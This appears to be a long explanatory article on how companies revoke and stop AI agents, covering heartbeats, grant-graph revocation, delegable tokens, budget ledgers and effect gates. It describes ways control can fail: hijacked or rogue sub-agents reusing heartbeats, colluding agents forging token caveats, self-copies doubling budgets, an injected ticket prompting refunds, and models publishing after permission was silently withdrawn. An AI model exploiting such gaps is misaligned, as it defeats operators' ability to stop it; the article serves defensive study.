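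A withdrawn identity keeps working for longer if the supplier's clock runs slow, because old heartbeats then appear newer than they are. In Deochake's tests, a clock 30 seconds behind increased that time from 40 seconds to 70. A typical uncorrected quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would take more than two weeks to fall that far behind. An attacker who can reset the supplier's clock could cause the same delay immediately.

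Deochake suggests that the parent sign some heartbeats in advance so that the agents can keep working through short outages. A supply for the next three epochs lengthens the 40-second window to 70 seconds, because the children can keep presenting heartbeats after the parent has stopped. An hour's supply would make the scheme no better than a one-hour token. Deochake points out that the company can still cut the agents off by replacing the heartbeat key, but then it has to reach every supplier, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

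Human control depends most on the assumption that somebody can stop the heartbeat. In this design the parent agent produces it, so a hijacked purchasing agent will go on vouching for its sub-agents until the company manages to shut it down. Secure hardware doesn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to use the key. The company should run the heartbeat on a separate service that the agent can't control, and give a named person the power to stop it.

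Stopping just one sub-agent is harder than Deochake suggests. In that design, the parent stops sending the sub-agent the heartbeat. But all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, and every proof they send contains a copy, so a rogue sub-agent could get the current heartbeat from a sibling and keep working. To withdraw one sub-agent reliably, the parent would need a separate heartbeat key for each.

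The scheme also covers only services that check for heartbeats. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that if a sub-agent has used its credential to obtain another token, or to start a job that no longer checks the credential, stopping the heartbeat may not revoke the token or stop the job.

### When honest agents lose their heartbeat

The supplier can't tell whether a heartbeat stopped because of a network fault or because the company stopped it on purpose, so it refuses the agent in either case. Deochake simulated 100 agents that randomly lost some of their heartbeats. Suppliers wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. Sending each heartbeat over two independent routes cut the 0.15% to 0.01%.

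Real failures are rarely so evenly spread. If the server that signs the heartbeats crashes, every agent loses access within 40 seconds, and the second route doesn't help because there is nothing to send. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. With one-hour tokens renewed every half hour, agents would keep their access through any interruption shorter than 30 minutes. Deochake acknowledges that a 40-second freeze is unacceptable for critical work and proposes an optional grace period, which would let a withdrawn identity keep working for that much longer.

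For the purchasing agent, this trade-off is reasonable. A laboratory can usually wait an hour for pipette tips, and the company could lose €1.3 million in that hour if a revoked agent kept ordering. But stopping an agent that adjusts the cooling in a sample freezer could destroy the samples. That agent might have a credential that lasts for hours but only lets it hold the temperature steady, and need a recent heartbeat for everything else.

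Recovering from a mistaken revocation also takes time. Microsoft says that when an administrator disables an account and then re-enables it right away, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it again, and Exchange 35 to 40. People who know that a mistake will take half an hour to undo may hesitate to revoke an identity.

### Measurements that would settle the choice

The published figures come mainly from simulations, small test installations and a few measurements of one company's products. A company could measure how long its own revoked identities keep working by revoking test agents at random times and having them repeat a harmless request at every supplier until all of them refuse. It should report the slowest supplier as well as the average, because a revoked agent can move its orders to any supplier that still accepts them.

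The sample has to be large enough to catch rare delays. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of revocations take effect within a minute, the company would need about 300 trials without a failure.

The company should repeat the trials with parts of the network switched off, including the links inside a supplier's own systems where Liu and colleagues found the gap. That would show which suppliers fail open. It should also record how often and for how long the status or heartbeat service goes down, and what the refused orders cost.

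If pushed signals reached every supplier within a minute even during faults, heartbeats would add little for agents that are always online. If some suppliers regularly missed the signals, heartbeats or very short tokens would be worth the outages they cause. Action limits would suit agents whose speed varies widely and whose individual actions do limited harm.

The company also needs to know how long its staff take to notice a problem, because none of these methods does anything until someone decides to revoke the identity. If Weber takes ten minutes, the purchasing agent spends €216,000 before the window opens. A 40-second window brings the total to €230,400, a five-minute window to €324,000, and a one-hour window to about €1.5 million.

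## Which other agents lose authority when one grant is revoked

When Anna Weber revokes the purchasing agent at 2 p.m., her decision also affects agents she may not know about. The purchasing agent has started several sub-agents since the morning, and some of those have started others. Somebody has to work out which of them should stop.

The agents that lose authority are easy to identify if all the agents form a tree, in which every agent has exactly one parent. Suppose the purchasing agent has started one sub-agent for each of three suppliers, and one of those sub-agents has started another to compare prices. All four got their authority from the purchasing agent, so revoking that agent should end all of them. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity platform that does this in production. When an operator deletes an agent, the platform goes down the tree level by level and revokes every descendant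 and its API keys. Deochake's heartbeats have much the same effect without a list of descendants, because the sub-agents fail once their parent stops sending them.

### When two principals share an agent

Delegation no longer forms a tree when two agents delegate to the same specialist agent. Suppose Jonas Keller, who manages repairs at the instrument maker, also has an agent. His agent and Weber's use the same shipping agent to book couriers. For international shipments, the shipping agent delegates to a customs agent that a freight company runs.

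```
Weber  → purchasing agent ─┐
                           ├─→ shipping agent → customs agent
Keller → repair agent ─────┘
```

If the company revokes the purchasing agent's grant to the shipping agent and every grant that derives from it, the shipping and customs agents both stop. Keller's customers then wait for their repaired instruments, although nobody withdrew his approval.

Leaving the shipping agent alone is also risky. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* warns that a shared worker can make withdrawn authority look valid if it stays active without changing the grant it relies on. The shipping agent might keep booking couriers for Weber's cancelled orders, and the couriers would see an agent in good standing. The paper proposes switching each continuing job, in a single step, to a grant that is sufficient without the withdrawn one. If Keller's grant covers only repairs,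 Weber's jobs have no grant to switch to and must stop.

### VERA: withdrawing one grant at a time

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, set five requirements for revocation in such a graph:

- A revocation names the grant it withdraws, rather than an agent's whole credential or everything beneath it.
- An agent with another valid path from a root keeps working.
- An agent that has lost every path stops, even if another organisation runs it.
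- A relying party can check the result from signed evidence it already holds.
- When several revocations happen together, the system works out their joint effect.

In VERA, each arrow in the graph is a signed grant, and an agent is active while at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a root. Write *G* for the graph, reach(*G*) for the agents that such a path reaches, and *R* for the set of revoked grants. The agents that lose authority are

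*T*(*R*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ *R*)

where ∖ means "without". Software traces the graph once with the revoked grants and once without them, and takes the difference.

The table applies this rule to the example, assuming that every grant covers the same permission to arrange shipments. It also shows two simpler methods. One cancels everything below the revoked grant, and the other does so only for agents that the instrument maker runs.

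| Revoked grants | VERA stops | Whole-branch cancellation stops | Company-only cancellation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing → shipping | Nobody | Shipping, customs | Shipping |
| Weber → purchasing | Purchasing | Purchasing, shipping, customs | Purchasing, shipping |
| Shipping → customs | Customs | Customs | Nobody |
| Purchasing → shipping and repair → shipping | Shipping, customs | Shipping, customs | Shipping |
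| Weber → purchasing and Keller → repair | All four | All four | All except customs |

The last two rows show why a system can't always find the effect of several revocations by adding up the effects of each one. No agent loses authority if only the purchasing agent's grant to the shipping agent is withdrawn, because Keller's path remains, or if only the repair agent's grant is withdrawn, because Weber's path remains. If two servers each handle one of these withdrawals using the original graph, both will report that no agent lost authority, and the shipping agent will keep working without a valid grant. The system can avoid this mistake by handling the withdrawals one after the other and updating the graph in between.

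A freight company can check VERA's answer without contacting the instrument maker's server. The evidence includes a path of signed, unrevoked grants for each agent that keeps its authority and, for each agent that loses it, a list of every grant the agent had accepted. The organisation that runs the agent signs this list. Without it, a dishonest issuer could leave out Keller's grant and make the shipping agent appear to have lost its authority. A signed roster of all the agents prevents the issuer from omitting an agent.

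All this relies on organisations signing truthful lists and on a shared body signing the roster. That shared body brings back a little of the central authority that VERA is meant to avoid. VERA also doesn't deliver revocations, so a supplier that hasn't heard about a withdrawal will do the computation correctly but on an outdated graph.

### How VERA performed

Liu and colleagues tested VERA with LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent, and in 8, agents from different organisations shared a parent.

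They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant. Cancelling the whole branch stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. Cancelling within one organisation did so in 49.0%, but it failed to stop at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary. In 320 cases, the agent that had received the withdrawn grant had another valid parent. VERA kept that agent working in all of these cases, while whole-branch cancellation always stopped it.

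VERA was almost guaranteed to be right in all 1,960 cases, because the researchers used its rule to define the right answer. The failure rates of the simpler methods are more informative, though they depend on workflows that the researchers designed. Repeating each combination 20 times showed that the software was stable, but it didn't test any new kinds of workflow. The researchers also examined 28 published LangGraph applications and found a node with several parents in 31 of the 47 graphs they extracted. Those graphs show the order in which a program's steps can run, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies delegate authority.

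To test simultaneous revocations, the researchers generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents and withdrew two to four grants to the same agent. In about 21% of cases, combining the results of revoking each grant separately missed at least one agent that lost authority. That rate depends on how they built the graphs, but a company that closes a project or discovers a stolen key will often withdraw several grants at once.

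In a graph of 2,000 agents, the prototype needed only about 2 milliseconds to find which ones had lost authority and about half a second to check the signatures. A supplier would run both steps once for each batch of revocations, not for every order.

### Tokens that agents can narrow offline

VERA needs a record of every grant. Some token formats let an agent pass on part of its authority without telling anyone. This is fast and works offline, but the issuer has no record of those grants.

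Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a token to which any holder can add restrictions, or caveats. The construction uses HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key. The issuer takes its secret *k* and computes a tag for the new token:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

To add the caveat *c*₁, "orders up to €2,000", the purchasing agent computes

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

and gives the sub-agent *c*₁ and *t*₁ but not *t*₀. The sub-agent can add "until six o'clock" in the same way. It can't remove the €2,000 limit, because it would have to work backwards from *t*₁ to *t*₀. A supplier that knows *k* recomputes the chain and compares the final tag.

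The supplier's knowledge of *k* is a problem, because anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one. Agents in the middle of the chain don't know *k*, so they can't tell whether the caveats they see are real. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes how two dishonest agents could exploit this. One shows an honest agent a false caveat, such as "this supplier only" in place of "any supplier". The honest agent adds a restriction that makes sense given what it saw, then passes the token to the accomplice, which restores the original text so that the final tag is valid. The honest agent could ask an outside service to confirm the caveats, but this brings back the network delay that macaroons avoid.

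Biscuits, a newer format, replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a Biscuit as a sequence of signed blocks containing facts and rules that a verifier can evaluate locally. The supplier needs only a public key to check a Biscuit, and can't use that key to forge one.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) applies Biscuits to agents. Each delegation adds a block of about 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. The software refused all 600 attempts at misuse, including 100 in which an agent tried to use a tool that nobody had delegated to it. But none of the six kinds of attack used a revoked token. To handle revocation, *AIP* mostly relies on token lifetimes of less than an hour, with an optional revocation list.

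### "Largely unsolved"

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, called revoking access across chains of agents a critical and "largely unsolved" problem in its October 2025 whitepaper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. If a user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to revoke the offline tokens that agents may already have passed down the chain.

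Biscuits contain the information needed to revoke a token and every token derived from it. The library's source code on Docs.rs gives every block its own revocation identifier, and a narrowed token keeps the blocks of the token it came from. If the instrument maker publishes the first block's identifier, suppliers can refuse every token that agents derived from the original, including ones the maker never knew about.

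The company still has to get that identifier to every supplier, with the same delays that affect revocation lists. Stopping one sub-agent without stopping the others is harder. The company needs the identifier of that sub-agent's block, which it may not have because the purchasing agent created the block offline. Requiring agents to report each new block would fix this, but they would lose some of the independence that makes offline tokens attractive.

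The whitepaper recommends pushed security signals and credentials that expire after a fixed number of actions, the approach that Parakhin later simulated. It also notes that exchanging tokens online simplifies revocation, since a central server controls each new grant, but adds delay. UCAN, a token format for delegation without a central server, has its own specification for revoking individual delegations. It lets anyone who can revoke a delegation pass that power to somebody else. Weber could use such a rule to let the company's security team revoke delegations when she is away.

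Progress since then has been partial. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found that services still had no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions along a chain. If the company's token permits "consumables" and the distributor's software recognises only "stock orders", the distributor can't automatically check whether a sub-agent's grant is narrower than its parent's. VERA specified which agents should lose authority but didn't settle how to deliver the revocation. The Foundation's assessment is still broadly right for chains of offline tokens.

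### Agents that replace, copy or restore themselves

A chain of narrowing tokens also doesn't limit total spending. In Prakash's design, a budget is a ceiling for each token rather than a running balance, so the software that runs the agents must track the total.

The problem gets worse when agents can change their own code. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two modified versions of itself. A rule that checks each version separately approves both, since neither exceeds the original's limit, but together they can spend 200.

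Their October proposal begins by separating an agent's software from its authority. Each version that goes into service is a new "generation", with a fresh number, one recorded parent and its own share of the budget. Two generations can run identical code without being the same agent for purposes of authorisation. A ledger outside the agents' control, which needn't be a blockchain, tracks the shares and enforces

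*spent* + Σ *remaining* ≤ *grant*

where the sum covers every active generation under one root.

Suppose Weber gives the purchasing agent a total budget of €10,000 and it spends €2,500. If it then splits into two copies, the ledger retires the original and divides at most €7,500 between them, perhaps €4,000 and €3,500. If the first copy spends €1,000 and an operator restores an older version of its software, the restored agent gets at most €3,000, even if it had €10,000 when that software last ran. Across all generations, the agents have spent €3,500 and €6,500 remains.

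When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single transaction, so the two can't both spend the same money. Ordinary replacement doesn't affect the successor's authority, but if the company later revokes the retired version, for instance because an attacker had hijacked it before it produced its successor, every generation descended from it loses authority too. Even a copy that was offline at the time loses its authority, because every action has to pass a check against the ledger. The company can keep useful software from a revoked line by issuing it a new grant from an independent authority, with independent approval.

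The prototype gave the intended answer in all 32 test cases. Zhu and Wang also interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and exactly one generation was active after each restart. A simplified method that checked each version only against its parent's limits got 29 of the 32 cases right, missing the duplicated budget and two cases of inherited authority. The researchers wrote the cases and the simplified methods themselves, so the scores mainly show which mistakes each rule allows.

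The prototype is stricter than many companies would want. Two active copies can't hold the same permission, so ten identical agents couldn't all order pipette tips from one supplier. The formal model allows copies to share a permission if the ledger counts the holders, but the prototype doesn't implement this. It also doesn't authenticate callers. Because each generation has exactly one parent, the design doesn't cover Weber and Keller's shared shipping agent. VERA does, but it doesn't track budgets, so a company that wants both would have to work out how to combine the two designs.

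### Restricting linked agents before revoking anything

Revocation is a drastic response to a suspicion. If a monitor reports that the purchasing agent may have followed instructions from a doctored web page, Weber might want its sub-agents to stop ordering while somebody checks. Revoking their authority would mean reissuing all their credentials if the report turned out to be wrong.

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes rules that separate the actions an agent's grants allow from the actions it may take at the moment. A security report can reduce the actions currently permitted, and recovery can restore them, but they never extend beyond what the grants allow. The agent's credentials stay valid throughout.

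Each request goes to a checkpoint outside the AI model, which checks the chain of grants behind the request and the reported condition of the agents in that chain. If a required report is missing or out of date, the checkpoint refuses the request. A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. If the purchasing agent is under suspicion, company policy might let its sub-agent look up existing orders but not place new ones. In jail mode, the sub-agent might only be able to read approved diagnostic files. These modes limit only what the checkpoint permits, so the company needs a separate sandbox to isolate the running program.

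Reports can also affect agents further up the chain. If the customs agent reads a malicious document while handling one of Weber's shipments, the checkpoint can reassess what the shipping and purchasing agents do in that piece of work. Keller's shipments can continue if policy treats them as unaffected. Letting them continue may be a mistake when the same customs agent handles both, so the policy should also be able to restrict an agent on every path.

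Khan and Syed haven't tested the design, and their examples show only what the rules imply. The design doesn't detect attacks, so if a monitor misses the doctored page, every agent stays in normal mode. Khan and Syed acknowledge that the rules will block legitimate work if they link too many agents and miss real dependencies if they link too few. Still, a temporary restriction seems a sensible first step, because the company can easily reverse it.

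### Stopping too much or too little

People who prefer whole-branch cancellation worry most about an agent that keeps working when it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues also count that as a security failure, but they treat stopping an agent with valid authority as a correctness failure. The best choice depends partly on why the company is revoking the grant.

If Weber's approval has ended, VERA's rule fits well, because nobody suspects the shipping agent and Keller still needs it. If an attacker has hijacked the purchasing agent, the shipping agent may already have accepted malicious instructions, so a valid grant from Keller is little evidence that it is safe. The company should first restrict or stop the whole branch, then restore the shared agents as it checks them. If someone has stolen the shipping agent's own key, the company should revoke the agent itself, whoever authorised it. Liu and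 colleagues accept that revoking a single grant is the wrong response to a stolen key.

VERA's rule also leaves too much authority in place when an action needs two approvals. Suppose the shipping agent may send hazardous chemicals only if both Weber and a safety officer agree. Losing either approval should end that permission, but under VERA's rule the agent keeps it as long as one path survives. Liu and colleagues say that such policies need a different calculation.

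Cancelling a whole branch suits a company that runs all its own agents, gives each sub-agent a single parent and can restart one in seconds. Stopping a price-comparison agent by mistake then delays work by a few minutes. It also suits agents that can make large payments or delete data, where one more action by the wrong agent may do more harm than a day's delay. Revoking single grants is better for specialists that many teams or companies share, particularly when an interruption would harm people unconnected to the revoked grant. For example, a hospital waiting for a repaired blood analyser shouldn't lose its delivery because Weber's approval to buy pipette tips expired.

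## Whether revocation stops work already under way

Suppose Anna Weber revokes the purchasing agent at 2 p.m. The company revokes the agent's token and shuts down its process, and every supplier learns of the revocation within a second. An order placed earlier can still go through. At 1.59 the agent ordered €1,800 of pipette tips, and the supplier's web server made all its checks, accepted the order and queued it for the warehouse. At 2.05 the warehouse software takes the order from the queue, charges the company and prints a shipping label. It doesn't check the token, because the web server already has.

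*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a similar case. The operator receives confirmation that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the token and sees the process exit. Although the cancellation, revocation and exit are all real, a queued message still takes effect.

Some researchers conclude that revoking an agent's identity is the wrong way to stop it. Revoking a credential only changes the result when a supplier checks whether the agent may act, so it doesn't stop work that has already passed the last check. On this view, the company should rely on an effect gate, a checkpoint outside the agent that every action must pass before it changes anything in the world.

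### What people expect a stop button to do

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that calls the model, runs its tools and gives people some controls. These often include an approval step that pauses the agent before a sensitive action, a cancel command and a time limit. In July, Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether such controls really stop actions. Khan began with what an operator would reasonably expect:

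- While the agent waits for approval, none of its sensitive actions takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never happens.
- Resuming the agent doesn't repeat an action.
- Once the operator sees that a run has ended or timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

No framework formally guarantees that revocation stops work already under way. Khan infers that it does from the names and documentation of the frameworks' controls, such as LangGraph's statement that developers can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input".

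The tests covered six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, the Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan's test programs used no AI model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. None of the six met all four expectations. Five of them let a person approve an action before it happens, but in all five a parallel action took effect while the person was still deciding. The sixth, CrewAI, collects human feedback only after the action.

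For example, the purchasing agent might ask in one step to change the delivery address and to order €1,800 of pipette tips for the new address. Only the address change needs Weber's approval, so the framework holds it back and sends the order. Weber doesn't recognise the address and refuses. She may well think she has stopped the agent, but the supplier already has the order. Deciding faster wouldn't have helped, because the framework finishes the whole step before it can accept her answer.

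Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions that LangGraph had scheduled for later steps. A developer can therefore avoid the fault by placing every sensitive action after the approval, though this is harder when the model chooses which tools to call together.

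The frameworks varied more on the other expectations. LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning, so any action the step took before the pause happens twice. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread kept running after cancellation. When a time limit expired, CrewAI kept its caller waiting until the late action had taken effect. The OpenAI framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which seems the most honest solution.

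These are ordering faults, in which software does things in the wrong sequence. They don't result from the model disobeying anyone, so a better-behaved model wouldn't fix them. About forty years ago, when programmers first had one computer run procedures on another, they found that cancelled jobs could keep running.

### How often the fault appears

Khan tested whether real models trigger the parallel fault by running each of three tasks 100 times on each of four models. A sensitive action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. The fault occurred every time a model proposed the sensitive action together with another call.

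Khan chose tasks that tended to produce the combination, and the test program always placed the sensitive action beside the approval instead of after it, so the 18% does not estimate how often deployed agents fail. On τ-bench, an independent set of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude used tools in 431 turns and never combined a sensitive action with a harmless lookup. They tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. However, GPT-4o sent two sensitive actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it sent any sensitive action.

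How often a model sends two actions at once depends heavily on the task. When Khan wrote tasks that clearly called for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o sent both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also provoke this fault. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o proposed the risky combination in 95 of 100 runs.

GPT-4o is more than two years old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the fault in the frameworks doesn't depend on the model. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, none of which describes a parallel action taking effect during a pause. Such actions may be rare, or users may not have noticed them. Even if they are rare, the fault is worth fixing for agents that can move money.

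### How an effect gate works

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool places an order, it submits the order to SoundGate and goes ahead only if the answer is "release". Each action has an identifier that combines the run with a key, such as the order number, that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate applies these rules in turn:

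1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still runs things in the wrong order, but an action that slips through during a pause now reaches SoundGate instead of the supplier. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate holding the sensitive actions, none of those actions took effect. But SoundGate holds only actions that the company has marked as needing approval, so in the address example it would release the €1,800 order unless the company had marked that order too.

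In 20 benchmark tasks, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes to data and typically added only about a thousandth of a second to each. If SoundGate is down, the tools must not act, so an outage also stops legitimate work.

Khan tested the rules with a model checker, which explores every state that a design can reach, and found no violation in about 75 million states of a small version. A separate proof covers any number of runs and actions. Khan then ran 12 million random operations through both the real program and the verified model, and the results always matched. This work uncovered two bugs that earlier tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice. The proofs apply to a model of the rules, so confidence in the running program depends partly on testing.

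### Every action has to pass through the gate

SoundGate's guarantee holds only if every action that affects the outside world goes through SoundGate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. Connecting a tool takes about 22 lines of Python, but someone has to find every tool that can change anything, and any tool they miss will bypass SoundGate.

Agents make this harder because they can request the same change in many ways. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) gives the examples of an API call, code the agent has just written, a shell command, a web browser and a database query. A rule that checks for a function named "place_order" would miss an order placed through the supplier's web form. An update may also change what the function does. The paper proposes putting a trusted adapter in front of each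 protected service to describe the change itself, such as who pays whom and how much. The system would block code that the adapter can't describe, or allow it only very limited effects.

Khan's solution uses the operating system to block a tool from every network address except SoundGate's. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, the tool fails with an error, so somebody will notice. Tools can also affect the world through shared files or memory, so Khan demonstrated Linux restrictions on those too. A company that can't impose such restrictions has to rely on its developers to connect every tool.

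Even complete mediation at the company wouldn't have stopped the queued order, because SoundGate would have released it at 1.59. After that, only the supplier could have stopped it.

### Where the supplier makes its last check

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls the last point at which anyone can prevent an action its "effect frontier". For the pipette tips, this might be when the warehouse hands the parcel to a courier. If the supplier last checks for revocation before then, a revocation that arrives between the check and the handover won't stop the shipment.

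Santos-Grueiro found such gaps in widely used systems, including Kafka, which stores streams of messages on several servers. In one test, every server had removed a client's permission, but a request that had already passed the permission check could still write its message. Santos-Grueiro's fix, Effect Fence, blocks new requests under the old permission and reports success only when earlier ones have finished. It doesn't undo those earlier requests.

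The messaging system NATS can report that no messages are stored or pending while a program is still acting on one it has already received. As in the warehouse example, an empty queue doesn't prove that work has stopped.

The tool that Santos-Grueiro tested can't restrict a GitHub merge to the version of the code that a person approved, although GitHub's API supports this. If someone changes the code just before the merge, the agent can merge something that nobody approved. Santos-Grueiro chose these systems for their variety, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. The Kafka fix covers one type of write in a small test deployment.

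The paper also separates three claims that a supplier might make after a revocation: that the agent can't start new orders, that no earlier order can still have an effect the company would reject, and that all the agent's orders have stopped. Weber mainly needs the first two. If the supplier promises only the first, the 1.59 order can still ship.

What an agent does can also differ from what was approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as when somebody rewrote a script between its approval and its use.

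The paper proposes that services check authority in the same indivisible step as the change, so that no revocation can fall between the two. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were asked to fix bugs and publish the code. After the agents had read their permission to publish, the researcher withdrew it without telling them. A release service that checked only whether the code was consistent published it all 12 times, while one that also checked the permission never did. In 11 of 12 cases, the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

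Telling the agent about a withdrawal helps but doesn't replace the check. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without valid authority when it wasn't told about a change, and only one when it received a notice. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, still completed 15 when notices were sent, mostly because it had sent its request before the notice could arrive.

### Accounting for everything under one root

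A company with forty suppliers has to combine forty answers about whether work has stopped after a revocation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a method for this. Its goal, called root-scoped quiescence, is to prove that a withdrawn grant can't cause any new action, while allowing agents with other valid authority to continue.

Suppose the supplier forwards some of the purchasing agent's orders to a distributor. The method has four steps.

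1. **Cut the root.** The company's ledger retires the agent's grant at a single recorded point. Nobody can issue or extend authority under that grant afterwards. The ledger also fixes a list of the messages that services have already sent one another under it.
2. **Install barriers.** The supplier and the distributor each write a barrier into their own logs. Each refuses any action under the old grant that comes after its barrier, and signs a receipt for every relevant action that it accepted earlier. Because each service goes by the order of entries in its own log, nobody has to compare clocks.
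3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message on the company's list must have exactly one outcome. The recipient accepted it, refused it at the barrier, or let it expire.
4. **Give a verdict.** A separate program checks all the evidence.

The third step is necessary because two truthful reports can be misleading together. The supplier may report that it has nothing left to send, just after forwarding an order. The distributor may report that it has received nothing, just before the order arrives. To catch this, the checker requires

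*S* = *T* = *A*

where *T* is the list fixed at the cut, *S* is the set of messages that the senders report, and *A* is the set whose outcomes the recipients report. It compares individual identifiers, because with simple totals one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The verdict can be one of three:

- **Quiescent:** every service has installed its barrier, and the evidence accounts for every earlier action and message.
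- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows something still live, such as an order on its way to the distributor.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because the distributor hasn't replied.

The checker never turns silence into success, however long the company waits.

The pipette tips may still arrive after a quiescent verdict, depending on when the order stops needing permission. Each service's description has to specify this point for its actions. If the supplier sets it at acceptance, the 1.59 order falls before the barrier, gets a receipt and ships. If the supplier sets it at dispatch, the barrier stops the order. The verdict could be "quiescent" in both cases, so the company should agree on this point with each supplier in advance.

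The researchers tested a working version on 17 registered cases, and all 17 gave the expected result. The most useful comparison involved a program that had already scheduled an action when the operator intervened. The action still took effect in both tests that used cancellation alone, and in the test that cut the root without installing a barrier. The service refused the action in both tests that combined a cut with a barrier. It also refused after a restart, and when another process was working from an out-of-date copy of the ledger.

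A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered and rehashed to hide the changes. The tests ran on a local ledger and contacted no real supplier or network service. They show that the software follows its rules in these cases, but not that a company could list every service its agents reach or persuade its suppliers to install barriers.

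### Why a receipt doesn't mean the agent has stopped

Weber's screen will probably show "revoked" long before anyone has evidence like this. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu et al.) divides revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a message about it |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
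| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the agent |
| C5 | No forbidden action took effect during a stated period |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment with a blocked link, the receiver behind the link reached C3 while its gateways kept accepting calls. The researchers also prove that no rule based only on stages C0 to C3 can reliably tell whether a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical evidence up to C3, but in one every gateway then refuses the agent, while in the other a link fails and one gateway lets a call through. The rule must give the same result for both. If the result is "complete", it is wrong for the faulty revocation, and if it is "incomplete", the rule can never confirm a successful one.

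The researchers compared three rules for deciding whether a revocation was complete, using eight test cases of which only one was a completed revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false reports of success. Waiting for C4 still gave five, for example in a case where a forbidden action had already taken effect. Their monitor, which requires evidence from every stage, classified all eight cases correctly. The researchers designed both the cases and the monitor, so the comparison mainly illustrates what the simpler rules miss.

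The monitor's "complete" status covers only a fixed list of gateways and calls over a fixed period. It doesn't cover a gateway that nobody listed or an order placed after that period. If a forbidden action takes effect, it is still a violation even if confirmation arrives later. A useful screen for Weber might show that 38 of 40 suppliers are refusing the agent, two haven't confirmed, and one order has gone through since 2 p.m.

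### Why an effect gate needs identities

People who favour revocable identities reply that an effect gate needs a way to identify what to refuse. If Weber withdraws her approval while Jonas Keller's repair agent is still ordering parts, the supplier must be able to tell her orders from his. Without authenticated credentials, the supplier could refuse everyone or trust whatever name a hijacked agent put on its order.

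The design of the effect gates supports this reply. SoundGate requires each human decision to carry a code made with a secret key, because otherwise anyone who could reach the gate could approve an order. It doesn't protect against a compromised tool connection that gives false information or bypasses the gate. Root-scoped quiescence depends even more on identity, since each service must identify the grant that every order relies on.

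*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* shows that a gate must also track which facts belong to which approval. Suppose Weber approves an order under version 7 of the supplier's price list. The supplier issues version 8, and a colleague approves the same order at the new prices but later withdraws that approval. If the gate checks separately for a live approval and for an approval at the current prices, Weber's approval passes the first check and her colleague's withdrawn approval passes the second. The gate would then release an order that nobody currently approves at those prices. Santos-Grueiro avoids this by requiring every signed claim to name the same approval.

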